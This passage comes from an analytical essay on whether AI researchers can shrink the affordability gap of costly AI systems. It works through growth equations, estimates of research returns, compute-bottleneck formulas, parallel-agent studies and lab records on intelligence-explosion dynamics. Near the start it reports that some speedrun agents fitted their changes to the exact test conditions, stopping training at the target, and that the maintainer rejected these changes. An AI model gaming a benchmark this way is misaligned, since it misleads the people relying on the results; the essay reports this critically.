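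Finally, a gain may apply only to the exact conditions of the test. Some of the speedrun agents stopped training as soon as the model reached the target, or froze part of the model when it came within 0.001 of it. The maintainer rejected these changes as too brittle.

Kernels can have the same problem if an agent tunes them for one input size. Suppose a new kernel is three times as fast as the old one on prompts of one length, which took up 10% of the old kernel's running time, but takes 10% longer on all others. It saves 6.7% of the total running time on the first group and adds 9% on the rest, so the total rises by 2.3%. AgentKernelArena, one of the newer benchmarks listed in *MetaKernelBench* (2026), is designed to account for whether an agent's improvements generalize.

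### Small savings and new methods

Together, the tests suggest that agents can find savings of 10% to 20% in code or training methods that people have already worked on, but seldom invent a new method. Fable 5's 17% cut in training steps makes training about 1.2 times as efficient. An equal improvement in running costs, if a developer could make one, would lower a cost ratio of 1.2 to about 1. An AI with a ratio of 10 would need about 12 such improvements, and the apple-picking argument is a reason to doubt that the same model could keep finding them.

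Agents may still be well suited to finding some of the larger savings. Distillation and shorter reasoning can both be scored by the cost of reaching a fixed quality, so they resemble the speedrun more than the open-ended case studies. Kirgis and colleagues expect quick progress on efficiency for this reason. But a speedrun trial takes minutes on eight chips, while distilling a human-level model could take weeks on thousands. An agent that needs hundreds of trials to find a good method would be far more expensive to use on distillation.

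People and agents may therefore save more together than either would alone. Each new method people invent gives agents new settings to tune and new combinations to try, as the human records did in Prime Intellect's earlier experiments. The savings would then continue only as fast as people supplied new methods. To replace those people, an AI would have to do more than today's agents have done in these tests, and a developer could not tell from speedrun scores alone that it had built such an AI.

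## Calculating the feedback from cheaper AI to more AI researchers

Simple arithmetic shows that when an AI system starts out expensive, the feedback from cheaper AI to more AI researchers is weak until most of the affordability gap has closed.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer reserves chips costing $1.2 billion a year for its AI researchers. The number it can run is:

AI researchers = yearly chip budget ÷ yearly cost of one human-equivalent

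At a cost ratio of 10, one human-equivalent costs $6 million a year, as in the earlier examples, so the budget pays for 200 of them. If the developer's research then doubles inference efficiency, each one costs $3 million and the same chips run 400. When the cost ratio reaches 1, the chips run 2,000.

Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is also harder to find. In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate these opposing effects with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs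 finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress holds a steady pace when each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

### The growth equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fit real data to an equation that the economist Chad Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adapts the same equation to AI software. For running costs, it becomes:

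growth rate of S = g × (L ÷ L₀)^p × S^(−p ÷ r)

- S is inference efficiency, which starts at 1. When S reaches 10, the system costs a tenth as much to run.
- L is the research workforce, counting people and AI human-equivalents together, and L₀ is the human staff at the start.
- g is the growth rate that the human staff would achieve alone at the start.
- p is the penalty for working in parallel. If p were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast.
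- r is the returns to software research, or how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Forethought uses 0.3 as its central value for p, so doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. This value is the product of 0.6, which accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and 0.5, which accounts for progress also depending on computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the 0.6.

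Once AIs do nearly all the research, L grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(p × (1 − 1 ÷ r)). If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If r is below 1, growth fades. With p at 0.3, the change is gradual:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Eleventh doubling, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9% longer | 2.4 months |
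| 1 | the same | 1 month |
| 1.3 | 5% shorter | 0.6 months |

An affordability gap can close even if r is below 1, because a tenfold gap is only 3.3 doublings. Eth and Davidson give an example with r at 0.7 and no parallel penalty. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but a tenfold gap would still close in about five months. Whether r is above 1 matters much more after the gap has closed.

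### People in the workforce weaken the feedback

The threshold of 1 applies only when AIs do nearly all the research. If people still do much of it, a doubling of efficiency doubles only the AI part of the workforce. Suppose S rises by 1%. The workforce grows by 1% times the AIs' share of it, which raises the pace by p times that amount, while the greater difficulty lowers the pace by p ÷ r percent. With staff and chips fixed, growth therefore speeds up only if:

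AIs' share of the workforce × r > 1

With 200 AIs beside 1,000 people, the AIs make up one sixth of the workforce, so r would have to be above 6 for the loop to accelerate by itself. At an r of 1.3, the AIs would have to make up 77% of the workforce, which means about 3,300 of them. In this example, a $1.2 billion budget would cover that many only after the cost ratio had fallen to 0.6, when the AI would already be cheaper than people.

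Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general condition of this kind. They multiply the strengths of the links along each feedback path and add the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help. For current AI, with ability measured on an index from Epoch AI, the condition requires each extra point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

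Cunningham and colleagues also count AI research as automatable only when AI can make the same improvements as human researchers at the same cost. By that definition, an AI with a cost ratio of 10 has not yet made research automatable, however good it is.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a kind of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Erdil and colleagues did this for five fields:

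| Field | What improved | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Computing needed for training | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic problem solvers | Running speed | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | Running speed | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | Running speed | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but the chess estimate has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the chess program Stockfish and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other fields, they had a single average rate of improvement and measured effort by counting the people who published on the subject.

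Chess also shows that a simple estimate can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the equation to the whole history gives 0.8. The published estimate for computer vision is almost identical to the result of simple division, so a more detailed history might change it as much as it changed the estimate for chess.

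The five fields don't include language models, so Eth and Davidson started from the value of 1.4 for computer vision. They raised it to a range of about 1 to 4 because language models also improve after their main training and become more capable as well as more efficient. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, while Eth and Davidson's scenario holds hardware fixed.

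Newer estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, instead estimates r from approximate growth rates for a developer's staff, computing and efficiency. Its estimate is just below 1 if staff and computing grow together, and about a third of that if only the research workforce grows.

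### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden used the growth equation to simulate what would happen after AI had taken over all of a developer's research. Their simulation holds the number of chips fixed and draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
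| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

As software approaches its limits, r falls steadily to zero, so even progress that starts out explosive eventually slows. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace from better software and more chips combined. Forethought assumes that each contributed half, so making three years of progress in one year through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

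Davidson and Houlden reached the middle value of r by repeatedly adjusting the same 1.4 from computer vision. They doubled it to account for greater ability and raised it again for improvements after the main training, which brought it to 4. They then cut it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer explore methods that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because developers would already have found many of the easier improvements. The final figure is close to the original only because the large increases and decreases nearly cancel.

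The range chosen for r also largely determines how often progress accelerates. Because r is sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, it starts above 1 in 58% of runs. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

### Counting only efficiency gains

The main simulation counts a smarter model as an increase in the workforce. That makes sense for forecasting AI progress, but here we need to know how quickly a system of fixed ability becomes cheaper. An appendix to the same paper estimates r for running costs alone, which is closer to what we need.

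Davidson and Houlden again start from 1.4, which describes savings in training, and convert it to a figure for inference. They rely on a 2022 DeepMind study known as the Chinchilla paper, which found that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in proportion. If a better method lets a model half the size reach the same quality, that model also needs half the data. Training it then costs a quarter as much and running it costs half as much, so two doublings in training efficiency correspond to one doubling in inference efficiency.

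Other methods save as much in running as in training, so the conversion lowers r by a factor of 1 to 2. Davidson and Houlden settle on an r of about 1. They then raise r to between 1 and 2, because distillation, lower precision, better caching and sending easy work to smaller models make a system cheaper to run without a better training method. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

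That conclusion looks too favorable for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. The appendix omits the main estimate's three downward adjustments, which together lowered r from 4 to 1.2. The same proportional cut would lower the range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. If the developer keeps buying chips, part of the cut no longer applies, so values around 1 remain plausible.

The simulation's range of 10^6 to 10^16 describes how much further software could raise a model's ability with the same training computation. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much less room to cut the computation while keeping ability constant. A system that costs 100 times as much as a person needs only a 100-fold saving to match the person's cost, but nobody has shown that even this much is possible.

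### Savings in training and savings in inference

If the developer in the example halves the cost of inference, it can run 400 AI researchers from then on, up from 200. If it halves the cost of training instead, it can still run only 200, because the trained model costs as much to run as before. The saving may free some chips. If the next training run would have cost $1 billion, the $500 million saved could pay for another 83 AI researchers for a year, but keeping them a second year would take another $500 million.

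Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, therefore separates the fixed cost of training from the recurring cost of inference for every working copy.

A developer can turn cheaper training into cheaper inference, but only by training another model. It could train a smaller model for longer, or use more computation in training so that the model needs less reasoning on each task. Ten times more training can, within limits, replace 10 to 100 times more inference, according to the exchange rate that Ord cited and *GATE* also uses. That could close a large part of the gap for a system that depends on inference scaling, but the developer saves nothing until the new model is ready.

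Much of the evidence for fast software progress is about training. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. By the Chinchilla reasoning, running costs would have fallen only about 26-fold if all of that gain had come from models getting smaller. An AI that is very good at speeding up training could therefore expand its own workforce much more slowly than its research results suggest.

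### Starting from an expensive system

Forethought's simulation starts with abundant AI labor. Thirty AIs replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. In the growth equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the penalty for working in parallel and multiplies progress by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. Davidson and Houlden also looked at surveys of AI researchers before choosing 8 as their middle value.

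With 200 AIs beside 1,000 people, research labor grows by only 20%, which makes progress 6% faster. If the people alone would have cut running costs threefold in a year, the larger team would at first cut them at a rate of about 3.2-fold a year, so nearly all the early savings would have happened without the AIs. At a cost ratio of 100, the same budget runs just 20 AIs, and progress is 0.6% faster.

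Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AIs able to do all AI research will be expensive to run. These AIs might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to solve this problem soon, but do not calculate how long it would take. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, which would give one developer the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

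The growth equation can supply the missing calculation. It needs these assumptions:

- The developer has 1,000 human researchers and spends $1.2 billion a year on running AI researchers, each as good as a person.
- Everyone works on running costs, and each saving applies to the AI researchers at once.
- People alone would begin by cutting costs threefold a year, the estimate for software given earlier.
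- p is 0.3, and the possible savings have no limit.

The results also depend on whether the developer keeps growing. With fixed resources, it adds no staff or chips. With growing resources, staff and the AI researchers' chips increase in step, and total resources grow just fast enough for people alone to keep cutting costs threefold a year. (If the AIs push efficiency ahead of that trend, the next savings are harder to find, by the same S^(−p ÷ r) rule applied to the lead.) The table gives the years until the cost ratio reaches 1:

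| Starting ratio | r | Fixed resources, people alone | Fixed resources, with AI | Growing resources, people alone | Growing resources, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

With growing resources, the AI researchers bring parity forward by about three months in every row. The value of r hardly matters, because the gap closes before the feedback builds up. Even if r were only 0.5, a tenfold gap would close in 1.9 years. The AIs outnumber the people only after the ratio has fallen from 10 to 2. If the ratio starts at 100, it takes about two years to reach 10, and the AIs shorten that stage by two weeks.

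With fixed resources, the AIs save more time, from five months to over a year and a half. But even with their help, costs fall more slowly in every row than the threefold trend. Past savings came from developers that kept adding people and chips, and a few hundred AI researchers can't make up for the end of that growth.

Forethought's paper includes a variant in which AI initially adds only 10% to the pace of software progress. The chance of more than three years of progress within one year is still about 60%. But the boost rises to its full size over five years on a schedule fixed in advance, as the developer gets more computing power, so the variant does not test whether a costly system could produce that increase by making itself cheaper.

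### A larger budget for AI researchers

The three-month saving depends heavily on the $1.2 billion budget. The next table varies the starting number of AI researchers, while keeping the starting ratio at 10, r at 1 and the growing resources. It also shows results for a milder parallel penalty, using the highest value of p in Forethought's range.

| AI researchers at the start | Yearly cost at the start | Months to parity, p = 0.3 | Months to parity, p = 0.6 |
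|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 25 | 25 |
| 200 | $1.2 billion | 22 | 20 |
| 2,000 | $12 billion | 16 | 11 |
| 20,000 | $120 billion | 9 | 4 |

The bottom row has as many AI researchers as Greenblatt's scenario. Running that many would take more than twice OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. Even so, the gap takes nine months to close with the usual parallel penalty and almost four with the milder one. The scarce period could therefore last three months or less, as Greenblatt suggests it might, only with a huge initial workforce and a parallel penalty even milder than the mildest in Forethought's range.

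## Limits set by experiments and by parallel work

Testing an idea for cheaper inference requires chips. If a developer runs twice as many AI researchers without adding chips for experiments, it gets more ideas but can't test them any faster, and the AI researchers soon spend most of their time waiting for results. The growth equation above treats this as a mild constraint, since each extra researcher speeds up progress by less than the last, but enough of them can still make it arbitrarily fast. Critics think a fixed stock of chips sets a hard limit on the speed of progress.

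### A formula with a ceiling

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with this formula:

pace of progress = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is research labor. K, L and the pace all start at 1. The weight a describes how much experiments matter at the start, and ρ (rho) describes how easily labor can replace experiments. Progress has a ceiling if ρ is negative but not if ρ is 0, in which case the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), the form used earlier to divide a developer's chips.

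Suppose a is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1. With 1,000 times as much labor, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.25, and with a million times as much it falls to 0.06. As L^ρ approaches zero, the sum in brackets approaches 0.5, and the pace approaches an upper limit of 0.5^(−5), or 32, which it can't exceed however many AI researchers are added.

| ρ | Highest speed-up with equal weights | Highest speed-up with a weight of 0.7 on experiments |
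|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 6 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 35 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

The equal weights come from Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using instead the weight of about 0.7 derived earlier from Douglas's guess would lower the ceiling from 32 to 6.

Epoch AI researchers who raised the objection used a ρ of −0.4, from a study of American factories. Davidson reports that estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 with equal weights. But in these studies the ratio of labor to capital usually changes by about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold increase. Long-run estimates also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize to use the input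 they have most of.

### What developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the parameter for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies respond to a cheaper input by spending a larger share of their money on it, they are using it to replace the other input, while a smaller share means the two inputs work only in combination.

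Their results are elasticities of substitution, where a value above 1 corresponds to a positive ρ and no ceiling, and a value below 1 to a negative ρ. Whitfill and Wu first measured experiments by the computation they used and got an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labor could easily replace computing power. When they instead measured experiments by the number of full-size training runs the same computation could support, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

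The two answers differ because models grew faster than computation got cheaper. If the price of computation halves while the largest training run becomes ten times as big, a fixed amount of computation costs half as much, but a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies moved their spending from staff towards chips. Going by the price of a fixed amount of computation, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, but going by the price of a full-size experiment, they were paying more for something that had become expensive, presumably because staff couldn't replace it.

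The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate depends on the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which never changes under that assumption. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year, given earlier, put experiments and other unreleased work at nine times the cost of final training runs. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling, when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

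The second measure is probably too pessimistic for a developer trying to make one system cheaper. It is based on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but a system of fixed ability stays the same size or, if the work succeeds, shrinks. The measure fits better when the developer is working on the next, larger model.

Whitfill and Anson Ho have since argued that more analysis of such data won't settle the question. Spending records leave out the ideas that companies take from universities, for example. They would rather run two kinds of experiment. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they achieve. The other would test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organizations could afford to do this at full size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options, such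 as using AI agents in place of the human researchers. A developer could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a model becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of it. This seems right for work on inference, since most tests consist of running the model. It is less convincing for training, because a model that needs half as much compute to run may need as much as before to train.

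Critics reply that only experiments close to full size matter for progress, and that their number is fixed. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade without progress slowing down. This is decent evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but the number of researchers also grew a lot in that time, which may have hidden a slowdown.

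AI researchers could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. This works only for methods that behave the same way at every size, and many don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A developer that tested everything on small models would have missed much of that progress.

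So far, estimates of how much AI could gain by choosing and running experiments better are mostly opinion. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast, with separate chips to run them. Most named the time experiments take as the main obstacle, but they still thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast.

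Their estimates of the separate gains varied enormously, as three of the five show:

| Source of the speed-up | Researcher 1 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments without bugs | 1.3 times | 2 to 5 times | 1.05 times |
| Better-designed experiments | 1.15 times | 2 to 4 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.05 times | 10 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |
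| Better allocation of chips and staff | 1.2 times | 10 to 100 times | 1.05 times |
| Overall progress | 3 years' worth in 2 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 3 years' worth in 1 |

Researcher 5 expected progress to triple, but their four gains multiply to about 1.5 at most, so these numbers are closer to impressions than calculations. The numbers also fit almost any value of ρ. With equal weights and 900 times as much labor, the formula gives a speed-up of 2 if ρ is −1, 10 if it is −0.2 and 17 if it is −0.1.

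The interviewees said they would use so much AI labor to watch experiments constantly and stop the failing ones early. They would also run many more small experiments, which mostly require time to write the code. One would make many specialized versions of existing models, which takes little computing power but a lot of skilled work. Another expected companies to use their AIs to earn money for more chips. One warned that a larger workforce can slow a project down, since everyone has to review everyone else's code.

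*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the same main worry from a larger set of interviews, held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. If they are right, AIs doing research may use scarce chips to test poor ideas.

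Davidson is cautious about the overall conclusion. Forethought's note gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could, within a year, bring a gain equivalent to using 100,000 times as much training compute. Closing a tenfold affordability gap requires a far smaller gain.

### Testing cheaper inference

Reducing running costs takes less computing power than most AI research, at least at first. A developer can test a new kernel or scheduling rule by running the existing model on a few chips for minutes. Lower precision takes somewhat longer to test, because the developer must check that the model still gives good answers. Distillation and shorter reasoning require further training, and a new architecture requires training models from scratch, usually at several sizes.

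Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up inference work more than architecture research, because checking an inference improvement takes little compute. But they warn that these gains may come in a short burst, because some parts, such as kernels, may already be close to their maximum speed. The rest of a tenfold saving would then have to come from changes that need training runs.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents doing that kind of research at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs and no advice from people, turned a raw 4-billion-parameter model into a useful assistant. In 104 hours and 500 jobs, they produced a result slightly better than the version released by the model's developer. The agents had no quick way to predict whether a training method would work, so they had to train a model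 each time and then test it. They spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and under 4% reasoning.

The waiting cost very little, however. A company pays its staff while they wait, but an AI uses almost no computing power when it isn't producing tokens. The agents' inference came to about 9% of the project's $12,000 cost. If inference had cost ten times as much, the total would have been about $22,000. When experiments take up most of the budget, a developer can therefore afford a much more expensive AI researcher than the cost ratio suggests, although the shortage of experiments still limits how fast that researcher can work.

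### How many researchers can work at once

Even with unlimited chips, a million researchers could not finish a year's work in a minute. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models ignore this limit. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

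AI research has two limits of this kind. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, as in a training run, and more chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Trammell calls the tools and methods that help with this parallelization technology, and argues that the number of researchers a project can use depends on how good it is. What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast this technology improves:

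- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models still hold, and progress can explode.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because they can start with the same information and read each other's records. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but not an unlimited one. But copies of one model tend to approach problems in similar ways. In the ByteDance project, all four agents chose the same public dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives afterwards.

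Trammell proposed measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Wang, Chen and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026). They gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including GPU kernels, and kept the best result. When the agents worked separately, 20 of them achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 did. Simple statistics explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above.

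Letting agents share notes helped, but only in small groups. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The ten teams also beat 100 separate agents by an average of 27% across the 12 tasks. Organizing the same agents differently made more of them useful, which is what Trammell means by parallelization technology. The agents used a fairly small model, and agents using stronger models might cooperate better.

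Work that divides naturally into parts can use far more agents. *Agensh* (2026) had agents rebuild Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, in six hours. One agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 passed 55%. Each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Kernel optimization may be easier to divide among agents than research on training. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four separate agents produced a kernel that needed 14% fewer cycles than a single agent's for the same total spending, but they did no better than the single agent at training a small language model.

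### Why a small workforce feels these limits less

The limits matter most when AI researchers are abundant, but those researchers are scarce at the start of the affordability gap. In the earlier example, the first 200 AIs add much less to the workforce than OpenAI or Anthropic adds each year by hiring. Trammell himself thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them has.

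The next table repeats the earlier calculation of how long a tenfold gap takes to close, but adds a ceiling. It keeps the growing resources, the usual parallel penalty and an r of 1, and gives experiments and labor equal weights. The results are in months until the AI costs the same as a person.

| AI researchers at the start | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
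| 200 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |

Even the most pessimistic value delays parity by less than a month with 200 AI researchers, but it roughly doubles the wait with 20,000, the number in Greenblatt's scenario. The dispute over experiments therefore matters mainly once AI researchers are cheap and numerous, or if a developer can afford a huge number of expensive ones.

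The formula leaves out how long each experiment takes to run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicts that cycles of improvement will not get shorter than some minimum, however capable the researchers are. If each of the 3.3 halvings in a tenfold gap required a new six-week training run that built on the last one, closing the gap would take about five months even with unlimited AI researchers. Greenblatt's three months would then be possible only if the developer combined several savings in one run or found some without retraining the model.

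## Checking for acceleration in developers' own records

If AI researchers were already making their developer's models cheaper, the cost of running a model of fixed quality would be falling faster than growth in chips, spending and staff could explain. Developers grow so quickly that this is a demanding test. Anthropic's staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year and its spending on computing about fourfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to:

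(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs grew at those rates and ideas got no harder to find, the pace of progress would triple every year. But ideas do get harder to find, which can keep progress steady even while both inputs grow. A sudden rise in the pace could come from AI, a jump in resources or a new method such as reasoning. A new method may raise the pace only once, while a self-sustaining loop would keep raising it.

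So far, developers have mostly published information about code, benchmark scores and model quality. These are indirect evidence about the loop, because none of them is a running cost.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but DeepMind's internal index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

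The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of research. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the share for Google as a whole, which was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI cuts that to zero, each researcher gets 1.43 times as much done, and progress is about 22% faster by Greenblatt's formula. A gain of that size would be hard to see in an index that changes only when a new model is ready.

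A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be true. AI may do much of the work behind each new model while the pace stays the same, if the work is getting harder or if AI has taken over tasks that people would otherwise have done. The headline mentions faster releases, but a lab can release smaller improvements more often without progressing faster. The lab's work may also have changed between the two dates. But if Kavukcuoglu's recent gains include Argon's above-trend score, the two accounts conflict on what caused that score.

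The October report is the better evidence on acceleration because it compares measurements over time. Kavukcuoglu's statement includes no numbers and no estimate of what DeepMind would have achieved without AI.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text after pre-training alone. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower value means better prediction.

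OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. Converted to probabilities, the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and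 less than five months at the new one.

The timing fits poorly with the explanation that AI is now speeding up research on pre-training. A model released in early 2026 began training months earlier, and until June OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. AI could have contributed more to the later part of the fall. Pachocki writes in his post that a rapid series of advances in pre-training, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

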